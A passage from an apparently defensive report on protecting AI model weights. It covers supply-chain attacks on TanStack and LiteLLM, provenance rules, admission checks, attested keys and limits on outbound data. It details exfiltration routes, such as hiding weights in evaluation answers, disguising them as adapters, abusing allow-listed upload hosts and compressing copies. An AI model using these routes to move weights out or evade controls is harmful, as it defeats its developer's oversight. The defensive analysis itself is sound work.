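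| The right people approved the instructions | Records of review and approval | The reviewers missed the harmful part |

The first two claims were true of the altered Orion updates, but nobody at SolarWinds had approved the code that the intruders inserted.

Build provenance offers little evidence of approval, so version 1.2 of SLSA has a separate Source Track. It records how a commit was made, including who was involved, whether the project's review requirements were met and whether branch protection was on. Branch protection is a setting that blocks changes to a branch of the code unless conditions such as a review are met. A company can require both kinds of record before it accepts a package, so that an attacker who takes over a repository would also have to satisfy the review rules.

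Build records have to cover the workflow as well as the program. If someone approves a harmless program but an attacker changes its build instructions, the approval doesn't cover that change.

### A stolen copy still verifies

A signature protects the integrity of files but doesn't keep them secret. The verification conditions given earlier depend on the files, the manifest and the signer's key, not on who holds the files or how that person got them. If a thief copies the example model's three files and the signature file, the copy passes every check.

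The developer's signature may even help a thief sell stolen weights, because buyers could use it to confirm that the model is not fake or sabotaged.

A thief can delete the signature, and the model will still run. Converting the stolen weights to a lower precision changes every hash, so the signature no longer matches, but the model remains usable. Only encryption would make the copied file unreadable, and only as long as the thief doesn't also get the key.

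A signature can help the owner after a theft. If an unchanged copy appears online, the owner can compare its hashes with a signed manifest to show that it is the same model. A dated log entry can also show that the owner had the model before it leaked. This evidence may support a takedown request, but it cannot make the model secret again.

The Claude Code leak shows the same thing, although it involved no theft. A signature and complete provenance would have confirmed that the package was genuine even though it contained the source map.

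### Why signing can still hinder theft

Maruseac and colleagues present signing as a way to protect the people who receive a model. Signing can also make theft harder if the platform blocks actions that lack the right signature.

Signatures can keep altered software away from the weights. An admission check that requires a signature blocks a program that an intruder built elsewhere or changed after the build. The intruder then has to take over the process that builds or signs the software, which is usually harder than uploading a file.

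Signing can also restrict exports. Someone with the authority to release a model signs an approval listing the files' hashes, and a check at the secure boundary blocks any file whose hash isn't in a signed approval. A hijacked conversion job could still read the weights, but it would have no approval to send them out.

The approval to export a model has to be separate from the signature that shows the model is genuine. If the release check accepted any file with the company's signature, it would allow every signed model to be exported, including the most secret ones. An approval is safer if it also specifies an expiry date and a destination, since a company may want to send a model to one customer without allowing anyone to publish it.

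These arguments assume that the intruder cannot obtain the approval, so a company gains little if the same build job creates, signs and approves a package. The attacks on TanStack and LiteLLM show that the argument about admission can fail when an intruder gets inside the trusted process.

### Valid provenance on TanStack's malicious packages

On May 11, 2026, attackers published malicious TanStack packages within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Every package had cryptographically valid provenance.

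SLSA traces the attack to three weaknesses. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from outsiders' pull requests with the project's own permissions. The attackers opened a pull request, and their code planted altered files in a cache that TanStack's release workflow also used. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded these files, so the attackers' code ran inside a job that had permission to request an OIDC token. The code took the token from the runner's memory and used it to publish to npm.

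The attackers also used the token to obtain signatures through Sigstore. The provenance therefore listed the correct builder, repository, workflow and branch. A user who compared these entries with those of TanStack's normal releases would have found no difference. The token's short lifetime gave no protection because the attackers used it while the job was still running.

Some reports said the packages had SLSA Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project rejects this because the platform allowed builds to share a cache and let the build's code access the signing identity. The provenance was genuine but met only Level 2. The project says a Level 3 platform would have prevented the cache poisoning. It has an interest in defending its own scheme, but the requirements closely match the steps of the attack. It concedes that the scheme doesn't cover the unsafe pull-request setting that started the attack.

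A user who required L3 would have rejected the malicious packages, but also TanStack's legitimate ones, because both came from the same kind of builder. This rule is practical only for a short list of important programs whose makers have already moved to stricter builders.

A more precise automatic rule is to wait for the build run to finish and accept the package only if the run succeeded. This would have rejected all the malicious TanStack packages. TanStack's tests detected a problem, and both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. The packages were already public by then because the attackers' code had skipped the workflow's normal publishing step.

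Standard SLSA verification tools don't check whether a package was published from a failed run. SLSA estimates that an alert for such packages would have detected the attack within minutes. A more careful attacker could avoid the alert by letting the tests pass.

### How LiteLLM strengthened its releases after March

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports early evidence that the March attackers uploaded their packages directly to PyPI. If LiteLLM's genuine releases had carried provenance and users had required it, a direct upload would have failed the check.

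LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. Its *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) describes a plan to run tests, security scans and publication in separate environments and to use short-lived credentials. Separate environments prevent a scanner such as Trivy from accessing the publishing token.

By October, LiteLLM was making releases through a private repository and using PyPI's trusted publishing, which replaces a stored token with proof of the workflow's identity. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the project also signed its container images and prevented changes to the tags of existing versions. Only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. This is considerably more than most open-source projects do.

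### The signed malware of October 21

On October 21, this process "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0, as LiteLLM later put it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that had been in a public repository since May.

The key belonged to a deployment of LiteLLM's experimental platform for AI agents. On May 27, someone committed a configuration file containing it. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the team noticed the error and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody canceled the master key. It still worked 136 days later, on October 10, when the attacker used it to enter the platform.

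The platform needed access to GitHub so that its agents could propose code changes. LiteLLM had given it an unrestricted token belonging to an owner of the GitHub organization. The attacker took this token and gained owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's repositories. They then ran workflows that collected secrets, and obtained similar tokens for two engineers.

Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release without the account on the office laptop. IT-Administrator explains that the team wanted to deliver bug fixes to customers every day. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The new rule was supposed to require two people, but GitHub could only check for two accounts.

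On the day of the attack, LiteLLM at first suspected instead that the intruder had used a recently patched flaw to enter an internal deployment and had found the tokens in its logs. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* and IT-Administrator both reported this explanation. LiteLLM has since said that some of its early assumptions were wrong and that the analysis by Jensen and Wang, published on October 23, takes precedence.

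The malicious version was on PyPI for less than two hours, from 11:39 UTC. The Vanguard USA cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. LiteLLM's container images tagged "latest" and "main-stable" also contained the malware for a time. Fixed tags for old versions could not prevent this, because the attacker had published a new version and tags such as "latest" are supposed to move to the newest version.

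Help Net Security reports that the malware collected cloud, Kubernetes and source-code credentials, and that the attacker began testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours later. Some of these came from CI runners and from Kubernetes nodes (the machines in a cluster). The attacker mainly wanted to know which AI models the credentials could run, and none of the reports mention stolen weights.

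### The hyphen in LiteLLM's build record

LiteLLM's official GitHub repository is BerriAI/litellm. Help Net Security reports that the build record of the malicious container image listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm, which differs only by a hyphen. IT-Administrator explains that the attacker had altered the release workflow to fetch code from this lookalike, while the official source code for version 1.107.0 contained no malware.

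A rule that compared the recorded source with the exact expected name would have blocked the image, because an automated comparison would catch the hyphen that a person might overlook. The companies that installed the image either did not make this comparison or did not act on it. It is unclear from the reports whether the records for the PyPI packages also listed the lookalike, so the rule might not have protected people who installed LiteLLM from there.

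The attacker could probably also have avoided the mistake by using owner-level access to put the malicious code in the real repository for a few minutes. The record would then have contained the right name. To block that version, a user would have had to require evidence that someone had reviewed the exact commit. According to IT-Administrator, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off branch protection. A record of the source's history should show that change.

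A better rule for LiteLLM would have been to require an approval that someone with only a stolen token cannot give, such as touching a physical security key. LiteLLM's original restriction to one laptop had some of this effect. But an owner of a GitHub organization can change many of the organization's protections, so a system outside that owner's control should grant final approval.

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on October 23, and since November it has signed releases with short-lived Sigstore certificates, which it calls keyless signing. This removes a stored key that an attacker could copy and use later. But this alone would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker controlled the release workflow and Sigstore would still have issued that workflow a certificate.

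### Which rules would have worked

The table applies several verification rules to the TanStack packages and LiteLLM's container image. It assumes a user applied each rule automatically before installing anything.

| Rule | TanStack, May 2026 | LiteLLM image, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher's signature or provenance is valid | Accepts the malware | Accepts the malware |
| The source repository has exactly the expected name | Accepts the malware | Blocks it |
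| The build run ended successfully | Blocks it | Unclear; the attacker deleted the run's records |
| The builder meets SLSA L3 | Blocks it, along with honest releases | No protection if the builder qualifies |
| Someone reviewed the exact source commit | Accepts the malware | Blocks it unless the attacker can forge the review |
| An independent build gives the same result | Blocks it | Blocks it |

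Only an independent build would have blocked both the TanStack and LiteLLM attacks. In an independent build, another party compiles the official source code on separate machines and compares the result with the published package. Neither the altered files in TanStack's cache nor LiteLLM's altered workflow would have reached those machines. The same comparison could have exposed the doctored Orion updates, but SolarWinds did not publish its source code, so it would have had to arrange the second build itself.

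The comparison works only if two untampered builds of the same source code produce identical bytes. Many don't, because compilers may include the time of the build or process files in a different order. Developers have to remove these differences first, which can take a lot of work for a large program. A company can also skip the comparison and install the independent party's package instead of the original. SLSA points out that this also protects users from a fault in the original pipeline, but they then have to trust the rebuilder. Neither method protects against malicious code in the official source, because both builds will contain it.

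Few companies can check every record for the several hundred dependencies of an ordinary build. Under SLSA, a trusted party can check the records and sign a single statement of the result, called a verification summary. This saves a lot of repeated work, but a mistake by that party affects everyone who relies on the summary.

An AI company can limit the work further by applying the strictest rules only to software that will run on machines with model weights. It can also test each exact file, sign its own approval, and have those machines reject any file without that approval, even if the publisher signed it. Waiting a day before approving new releases would have been enough to avoid LiteLLM's malicious version, which PyPI quarantined in under two hours, but it would also delay urgent security fixes unless someone approved them sooner.

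## Controlling what runs beside the weights

A company can protect its model files by letting fewer jobs read them and by keeping unapproved code out of the jobs that must. Signatures and build records help keep out unapproved code only if the platform checks them and refuses to run software that fails. No single control blocks all four routes (copying, leaking a secret, altering software and publishing by mistake), so a company has to know which route each control blocks and how an attacker might get around that control.

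### Dependencies fixed by hash

A workflow that identifies an action by its full commit hash runs the same code every time, even after someone moves the action's tags. For packages, a lock file lists the exact version and hash of each dependency, and the installer stops if a download doesn't match. The tj-actions and Trivy attacks relied on victims' jobs picking up new code automatically, so fixed hashes would have kept that code out.

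In April 2026, GitHub recommended using full commit hashes and advised developers to be suspicious when outsiders propose updates to them, according to @IT's *「もう開発者はシークレットを使うな」 GitHubが「今日できる」4つのセキュリティ対策を紹介* (2026). A hash identifies code but not its author, so the hash of an attacker's imposter commit can look like the hash of a new version. A reviewer has to check that the commit belongs to the project's own history.

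An action can also call other actions and may refer to them by movable tags. In its March security roadmap, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that hashes are hard to manage at scale and that these nested dependencies are still hard to see. It plans to let a workflow list the commit hash of every direct and indirect dependency. If a hash didn't match, the run would stop before any job started, and reviewers would see each change to the list. GitHub aimed for general availability within six months. Even a complete list would not cover a program that an action downloads while it runs.

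Pinned versions also miss security fixes until someone updates them, as IlSoftware.it's *GitHub blocca Actions sospette con nuovo sistema di approvazione manuale* points out. A company therefore needs a routine for updates. An update can bring in malicious code, which a minimum age for new versions might keep out.

In February, GitHub (2026) made lists of permitted actions available on all its plans. Such a list stops an engineer from adding an unapproved action, but it would not have blocked the compromised tj-actions code at a company that had already approved the action by name.

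### Runners that exist for one job

Deleting a runner after each job removes any program an intruder left there to watch the next job. PyTorch was vulnerable to such programs because its runners persisted between jobs. Deleting the runner also removes the second copy of the weights that a conversion job writes to disk.

Replacing the runner after each job doesn't protect the job itself, because a script can take its secrets in seconds. Anything that outlives the runner can also carry an attack from one job to the next, as a shared cache did in the TanStack case. Jobs that handle code from outsiders should therefore not share a cache with jobs that publish. The disk image used to start new runners could also carry an attack, so jobs should not be able to change it.

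Starting a new machine for each job is expensive when the jobs use models, because the graphics processors sit idle while the model loads. At the 2 GB per second assumed earlier, a 2 TB model takes nearly 17 minutes to load. A company may prefer to reuse a machine for several jobs that handle the same model and the same customer's files. An intruder who gets into one job can then stay through the later ones, but finds little that the first job could not already read.

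### Separate runners for outside contributions

Strangers' code should run on machines with no secrets, no model files and no connection to the internal network. GitHub's ordinary trigger for proposed changes, pull_request, withholds secrets and write permissions from workflows that outside contributors start. Another trigger, pull_request_target, runs a workflow in the context of the project's own repository, with access to its secrets. A workflow that uses this trigger and then runs the proposed code gives the stranger the same access, as TanStack's did.

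GitHub scheduled a default block on the `pull_request_target` trigger in all public repositories for December 2, a month later than first planned (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Projects can still allow the trigger through an explicit policy. The block does not cover private repositories, so an AI company has to set its own rule for those that hold unpublished training code.

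GitHub's roadmap also includes central rules on who may start workflows and which events may trigger them. A company could allow only maintainers to start a release manually, although a thief using a maintainer's account could still do so. GitHub's feature for holding suspicious runs is harder to assess because, according to IlSoftware.it, GitHub has not disclosed how it selects runs or how often it stops harmless ones.

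Separate runners keep outside contributors' code away from model files and secrets until a maintainer accepts it. If the maintainer accepts a harmful change, that code runs in the trusted jobs too.

### Builds without network access

Most builds need the internet only to fetch dependencies, so a company can split the work into two jobs. The first downloads the packages named in the lock file and checks their hashes. The second compiles the software from those packages without a network connection. Hostile code in a package may still run in the second job, but it can't send secrets out or download more malware.

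Code that runs during the build can still alter the program or write a secret into the build log, which is how the Gheist attackers collected secrets. The build job therefore should not hold any secrets, and a third job should upload the result. This arrangement prevents copying and the theft of secrets during the build, but other controls are needed to deal with altered software.

The change takes work because some packages fetch extra files during installation, and engineers have to find and store those files beforehand. When GitHub published its roadmap, jobs on the machines it provides could connect to any outside address. GitHub promised in the roadmap to limit outbound traffic.

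### What to check before granting a token

With short-lived tokens, the cloud service grants access only if the CI service's signed statement about the job matches a rule the company wrote.

| Fact about the job | What can happen if the rule omits it |
|---|---|
| Who issued the statement, and for which service | Someone reuses a statement meant for another system |
| Organization and repository, by permanent number | A stranger registers a name that the company has given up |
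| Branch or protected environment | Anyone who can create a branch can run their own code with the credential |
| Workflow file | A newly planted workflow gets the release workflow's access |
| Event that started the job | A stranger's proposed change can start a job with access |
| Type of runner | A job on a reused or poorly protected machine gets the credential |

Every GitHub workflow gets its statement from the same issuer, so a rule that checked only the issuer would admit workflows from any GitHub user. A rule that accepted any branch of the right repository would have admitted workflows on the branches that Gheist's attackers planted. The credential also has to be narrow, because a job that converts one model only needs to read that model, from an address inside the secure boundary, while the job runs.

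These checks mainly protect against stolen secrets, since a copied credential is useless once it expires. They did not help TanStack, where the attackers' code ran inside the real release job and every fact in the statement was correct.

An intruder who can edit the trust settings can change them to give themselves access. wfx-loot did this to keep its access after victims had replaced their secrets. Build jobs should not have permission to change trust settings. The company should review changes to these settings as it reviews changes to code, and raise an alert when one is made outside that process.

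Some systems still require stored passwords. GitHub plans to tie each stored secret to a specific branch, environment or workflow, and to stop letting everyone with write access manage secrets. If GhostAction's targets had been able to tie every secret to an existing workflow, and had done so, the workflows the attackers added would have received no secrets.

### Approval by two people

Requiring two people to approve a change stops an insider from altering software or publishing a file alone. It also catches some mistakes, if the second person reads the change. RAND asks for two approvals for sensitive code from SL3 upward, with no way to bypass them by forcing a change through or editing the files directly. In one such bypass, reported by Help Net Security, the wfx-loot script forged the results of automatic checks to satisfy branch protection.

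Systems count accounts, not people. LiteLLM's October attacker held two engineers' accounts after the project had relaxed its approval rule, and needed nobody else. How likely this is depends partly on how many accounts can approve. If n accounts can, and each has an independent chance p of being in an attacker's hands, the chance that the attacker holds at least two is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

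With p at 1%, P is about 9% for 50 accounts and 0.1% for five. The true risk is higher because the events are not independent. One piece of malware can infect a whole team, and one server can store several engineers' tokens.

At SL4, RAND would require at least 24 hours between proposing and approving any change to the code through which people and programs use the weights. The delay gives others time to see the change and object if an intruder uses several employees' devices overnight, but it works only if someone looks during that time. RAND also suggests physical security keys for sensitive actions from SL2 upward, but malware on an engineer's computer could wait until the engineer touches the key.

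If an AI agent writes a change and another copy of the same model approves it, both may miss the same flaw or follow the same hidden instruction. At least one approval for software that reads weights should therefore come from a person.

### Google's admission check

The rules above apply to a change before it runs. An admission check applies them again at launch, to stop engineers from starting programs that skipped them. Google (2019) announced such a check, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), which is meant to protect users' data from insiders and from outsiders with an employee's stolen credentials. Borg, the system that runs Google's software, handles hundreds of thousands of jobs in clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each.

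Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how the company reviews and builds a code change. At least one engineer other than its author has to approve the change, and the approvers must include an owner of the system concerned. The approved code goes into a central repository. A build system then compiles it in an environment that the employees running the builds can't enter and that keeps builds from influencing each other. The build system signs a record of the sources, dependencies and settings it used, along with the hashes of the files it produced.

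Every service at Google runs under an identity, and the service's owners write a policy that lists what may run as that identity. By default, the policy requires that Google can trace the program to readable source code, that the code comes from the approved location in the repository, and that the launch settings have passed the same review as the code. The settings need review because the wrong ones can make a harmless program harmful, for example by having it write its output to an attacker's address. Changes to the policy also require review.

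When someone submits a job to Borg, its central controller checks the job with BAB. If the job fails the policy, the controller does not start it or issue it a certificate, even if the person who submitted it has permission to launch jobs. A job needs that certificate to prove its identity to other services, so the same decision controls both whether a program runs and whether it can reach data.

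BAB rechecks running jobs at least once a day. If a job no longer meets the latest policy, BAB notifies the service's owners. Someone who gets a harmful job past the launch check may therefore have time to copy a model before the owners respond.

In an emergency, an engineer can launch unreviewed code with a special flag and a written justification. BAB keeps a reference to a snapshot of the code and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. Without this override, a fault in BAB could prevent Google from repairing its systems. But an intruder can use the override too, and the notification only limits how long the intrusion goes unnoticed. For identities that can read weights, a company could require a second person to approve the override, though this would slow emergency repairs.

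BAB is strongest against altered software. It would have refused a program that someone compiled on a laptop or built from a lookalike repository. It is weaker against outside code, because Google often can't review every change that outside developers make. Google also makes exceptions, including one that is directly relevant to model files. It says that human review before launch suits the iterative development of machine-learning code poorly, so it uses other controls there, which it does not describe. A researcher who changes a training script twenty times a day can't wait for a review each time. At an AI company, the jobs that work most directly with the weights may therefore be the ones that a check like BAB suits least.

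Smaller companies can buy or build something similar. Many run their software on Kubernetes, which does not by itself check how a container image was built or who signed it, according to the payments company Block. Block added this check to the component that admits new workloads. Google sells a version for its own Kubernetes service. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* explains that a user can override a refusal by adding a "breakglass" label to the request, which then appears in the audit log. If an ordinary credential is enough to add the label, an attacker who has one and knows about the label can bypass the check.

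### Encrypted weights and attested keys

An admission check relies on the platform that enforces it. An administrator who controls the host machine can usually read its memory, and so can an intruder who has broken out of a container. Confidential computing addresses this by running a program in a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, which other software on the machine can't read. A company can combine this with hardware attestation to keep its weights encrypted until it has verified that a machine is running approved software.

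Let W be the weights and K the key that encrypts them, so that the disk holds only C = Enc(K, W). A typical exchange then has four steps:

1. The processor computes a hash m of the software in the protected area. That software creates a key pair and keeps the private key there.
2. A key service sends a new random number r. The processor returns a report signed with a key built into the chip, R = Sign(chip key, (m, public key, r)).
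3. The key service checks that the chip is genuine, that m is on its list of approved software and that r is the number it just sent. The last check prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
4. The service sends K, encrypted with the public key from the report. Only the software in the protected area can decrypt K and then the weights.

Someone who steals a copy of the disk can't use the weights on it. An administrator who starts a different program can't use them either, because that program's hash is not on the list of approved programs. Only the approved program can still copy the weights in usable form.

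That program still has the weights in readable form. If it contains a malicious dependency, the attestation is still accurate, so the key service releases the key. Whoever can add a hash to the list of approved software can also unlock the weights, so changes to the list need the same two approvals as changes to the code. The protection also ends if the program writes an unencrypted checkpoint to ordinary storage.

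RAND includes confidential computing at SL4, and its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it is important. RAND's conditions are stricter than those of the exchange above. The key must be created in the protected area and never leave it, which removes the key service as a target but makes it harder to use the same encrypted copy on many machines. The program must be audited in advance and output only the model's answers. The hardware must also resist someone with physical access. Graphics processors did not meet that condition in mid-2024, and RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production. A company should check its current hardware against each condition, since a product with "confidential" in its name may not meet any of them.

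### Interfaces that withhold the weights

Not everyone who works with a model needs its file. From SL3, RAND recommends that even authorized users reach the weights only through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. For fine-tuning, it suggests two functions. One takes the input as numerical vectors and returns the output of the model's last layer. The other takes gradients for that layer, which show how the output should change to reduce the error, and returns the gradients for the input. A researcher can then run their own training code on one machine while the weights stay on another.

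These functions are enough to train a set of vectors placed in front of every input. But LoRA changes matrices inside the model, so the machine that holds the weights would have to do that part of the training.

The interface to the weights has to be narrow. RAND warns that if a function returns any single weight a user chooses, the user can call it repeatedly to collect them all. An engineer could also extract the weights through a function that evaluates the model with any error measure the engineer supplies. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, so they don't meet this requirement. For such work, RAND suggests either strictly limiting output or using a room with an isolated network and no personal devices.

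### A fine-tuning service in separate jobs

Suppose a company lets customers fine-tune its private model by uploading plain-text examples, and keeps the finished adapters on its own machines. A single job that did everything would open untrusted customer files, read the base model and send results to an outside grading service. The company can instead split the work so that no job can both access model files and connect outside the secure boundary.

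| Job | What it handles | Model files it can read | Outside connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | The upload, which it stores unopened | None | Yes |
| Check | One customer's file | None | No |
| Build | Training software and its dependencies | None | No; a separate job downloads packages |
| Train | Checked examples | The base model | No |
| Evaluate | Test questions | The base model and one adapter | No |
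| Grade | The model's answers, as text | None | Yes, to the grading service |
| Serve | Users' questions | The base model and the adapters on that machine | No; a gateway passes text in and out |

The gateway can't read any model files. Training, evaluation and serving run only software that has passed an admission check, and they receive the key to the base model only after attestation. Each training job gets a token that lets it read only one customer's examples and write the adapter to only one place. After each upload, the company deletes the machines that checked the files.

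Code hidden in a dataset, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, would run in the checking job and find only the file it came in. A poisoned package could reach the training job if the build and the reviewers both missed it, and could then read the base model but not connect to an outside server. A thief with an employee's credentials, as at Fireworks AI, would find the customers' grading keys only in the grading job, and could not read the model store directly because it accepts only tokens from admitted jobs.

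Data still moves from one job to the next, and hostile code could use that to leak the model. A compromised evaluation job could hide pieces of the adapter in its answers, which the grading job would then send out. If the company passes on at most 1 MB of text per evaluation, leaking a 168 MB adapter would take 168 runs, and leaking the base model at 4 bits per weight (35 GB) would take 35,000. Adapters for a private model should stay inside the company for the same reason. If customers could download them, hostile code in a training job could smuggle the 35 GB base model out to a dishonest customer in about 210 files of 168 MB, each looking like an ordinary adapter.

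An administrator who gives the training job an outside connection "for debugging" makes a leak possible again. Changes to network rules and job permissions therefore need two approvals, and an automatic test should regularly try to reach the internet from the training machines. RAND recommends such tests at SL4, along with having a team of people try to get information out.

This design doesn't work for customers who insist on running their own training code. The company could offer them an interface like RAND's, but RAND intended that for trusted researchers. A safer option is to let them fine-tune only open models, on machines that hold nothing belonging to the company or other customers.

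### How the design compares with RAND's levels

RAND attaches US government standards to its levels, including several from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

| Level | Selected measures from RAND | Government standard | The fine-tuning design |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Weights only on servers; physical security keys for sensitive actions | NIST's Secure Software Development Framework | Meets them if staff use such keys |
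| SL3 | Two approvals; no standing access; no machines shared with other organizations | NIST SP 800-171, for contractors that hold sensitive government information | Meets the first two; the third rules out ordinary rented machines |
| SL4 | 24-hour wait; confidential computing; special hardware between the weights and the outside | FedRAMP High, for cloud services that the government uses | Has confidential computing; would need the other two |
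| SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information | Falls well short |

CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model describes how far an organization has moved from trusting everything on its own network to checking each request. RAND asks for a higher maturity stage at each security level up to SL4. Checking a job's token before every access to the model store follows the same principle. The NIST and CISA documents cover information systems in general, so a company can comply with them and still let a conversion job read every model it owns.

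RAND says that at SL3, no third-party service should have access to the weights. A company that sends its examples to an outside fine-tuning host and leaves the adapter there can't meet SL3 for the adapter, however good the host's security is.

GitHub's 2026 changes mostly help below SL3. They make poisoned actions and planted workflows harder for attackers to use. However, only two of the protections apply by default, the hold on suspicious runs and the block on pull_request_target, and both cover only public repositories. GitHub's machines are also part of a service shared with other organizations, so jobs that read weights should run elsewhere.

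### Cost and delay

RAND's experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Some said a model can't be secure unless the number of people who can access its weights falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND's own figures for SL3 are 100 people for access with limited output, 50 for direct access on an isolated network and 20 for making copies. RAND expects narrow interfaces to ease the conflict, since a researcher who can run an experiment without the weights file has less reason to want it.

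RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict SL4 review because they have so many dependencies. It also thinks securing or replacing them would take a very significant effort. A company that can't do this has to rely more on cutting the training job's outside connections.

BAB was easier for Google to introduce because most teams already used the same repository, build system and review process. A company with less uniform systems would probably have to do more work. Google began with volunteers before making the check mandatory, and it lets jobs without sensitive data run under looser rules. GitHub also supports gradual adoption, with a mode that reports which runs a new rule would block before the rule takes effect. Neither Google nor RAND gives figures for the delay to developers.

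In the talk *Security*, hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4. Labs don't publish their levels, so this is one person's estimate. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version from 2026, covers the top level and starts from the premise that AI data centers need standards that take productivity into account.

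The scope of a 24-hour waiting rule matters because five changes that each depend on the previous one would take at least five days. That delay would be intolerable for a training script but acceptable for a small program that controls access to the weights and changes a few times a year. A company that applies its strictest rules to everything can expect the kind of pressure that led LiteLLM to relax its approval rule. Counting emergency overrides is an easy way to notice this pressure early. If engineers use the override every week, the normal process is too slow, and an intruder's override will not stand out.

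## Controlling and recording what leaves

Some data has to cross the secure boundary, since users need answers and build jobs need packages. A company can restrict where data goes and how much leaves, and require approval for individual files. Any of these controls can fail, so the company also needs records that survive an intrusion.

### Lists of permitted destinations

A firewall can block all outbound connections except those to listed addresses. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents in restricted environments, blocks them all by default. According to NVIDIA, this includes calls to outside AI models unless the policy names them, and OpenShell logs each blocked attempt with its destination and the program that made it. Such a log can expose an altered dependency, for example when a build job that has always contacted the same four servers tries to reach a fifth.

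Other services allow outbound connections by default. A model deployed on Baseten, a model-hosting company, can contact any host on the internet through the two standard web ports. Customers can restrict a sensitive model to a list of addresses, but they must first ask Baseten to enable the feature.

A list of allowed destinations is much weaker if it includes one that accepts uploads. Suppose a conversion job may contact only GitHub and the company's cloud storage provider. Both store files for many customers, often at the same web addresses. An intruder can open an account with either and have the job send the model there, and the firewall will allow the connection because the address is on the list. Public package registries and services that collect error reports have the same weakness.

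A company can fix this by restricting the account as well as the address. Some cloud providers let a company specify which storage accounts its jobs may write to. Anthropic lists a similar control, which prevents anyone from writing model weights to storage outside its security perimeter. A proxy, a server that relays other machines' connections, can also allow downloads from a site and refuse uploads. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt it to tell the two apart, which gives the proxy access to every secret that passes through. Refusing uploads also doesn't stop small secrets from leaking, because a download request has enough room for a password.

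Lists of destinations also don't stop outsiders from fetching files themselves, as they could have done with Microsoft's 38 TB. The storage service has to refuse those requests. Anthropic rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, so a stolen token is useless on the thief's own machines. Databricks, which sells a platform for storing and analyzing data, tells customers they need both network controls and limits on what authorized users and jobs can do with the data.

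### Internal copies of package registries

Build jobs need packages from registries such as PyPI and npm, which also accept uploads from anyone with an account. A company can remove these registries from the list of allowed destinations by running an internal server that downloads approved packages, checks their hashes and stores them. Build jobs then contact only that server. The server can also enforce a minimum age for new package versions in one place. OpenAI had not yet applied such a limit to the two employees' computers involved in the TanStack attack.

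Many package servers fetch a missing package from the public registry as soon as a job asks for it. A hostile job can use this to leak data by putting it in the name of the package it requests, which the server then sends outside. A stricter server refuses the request until someone approves the package. Jobs should also have no permission to change the stored packages, or one hijacked job could alter what all the others install, as Wiz could have done with the shared image registry at Hugging Face.

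An internal copy doesn't make a package safe. If the server stores a malicious version before anyone discovers it, every job gets that version, and the company has to delete it from the server even after the public registry has removed it.

### The arithmetic of volume limits

A volume limit restricts how much data can leave, wherever it goes. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that model weights are far larger than most data that defenders protect, such as emails or source code. A company might therefore be able to set a limit high enough for normal use but too low for anyone to copy the model out. The limit would work even if an intruder had taken over every server that runs the model, as long as a separate device enforced it.

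The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the permitted rate. A connection of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) carries 125 MB per second. The table compares copy times at this rate and under a total limit of 1 GB per day, using the file sizes from earlier examples.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 1 GB per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret | About 100 bytes | Less than a millisecond | Less than a second |
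| Source code of 500,000 lines | 20 MB | 0.2 seconds | 29 minutes |
| An adapter | 168 MB | 1.3 seconds | 4 hours |
| A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 35 days |
| The same model at 2 bytes per weight | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 140 days |
| A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 1.4 years |
| The same model at 2 bytes per weight | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 5.5 years |

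A volume limit would lengthen the theft of the largest of these models from one night to years, giving the company many chances to notice it. But the same limit would delay the theft of an adapter by only a few hours and would not slow the theft of a secret at all. Because volume limits protect little besides large weights, a company whose main asset is an adapter or its training code has to rely on other controls.

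The last column assumes that data leaves at an even rate of about 12 kilobytes per second. If the limit only counts each day's total, the adapter can still leave in 1.3 seconds, using 17% of the day's allowance. The limit also has to cover the whole boundary, because if each of 200 machines may send 1 GB per day, together they can send the 140 GB model in about 17 hours.

A thief can also compress the file before sending it, a danger that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) addresses. A company should therefore base its limit on the smallest copy that would still be worth stealing. The limit can't show what is leaving because, as MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains, such limits deal only with the amount and rate of communication.

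### Limits on machines that answer users

Training and conversion jobs have little reason to send data outside, so a strict limit costs them little. The machines that answer users send data all day. Let U be the normal daily traffic, L the daily limit and S the size of the model. A thief who leaves normal traffic alone, so that no user notices a fault, needs

t = S / (L − U)

Suppose the service sends out 1 TB of text per day and the limit is 1.1 TB. The thief can then send 100 GB per day, so stealing the 2 TB model takes 20 days. A copy compressed to 4 bits per weight takes five days. If the thief blocks all the answers and uses the whole limit, the compressed copy leaves in about 11 hours, but users would complain long before that.

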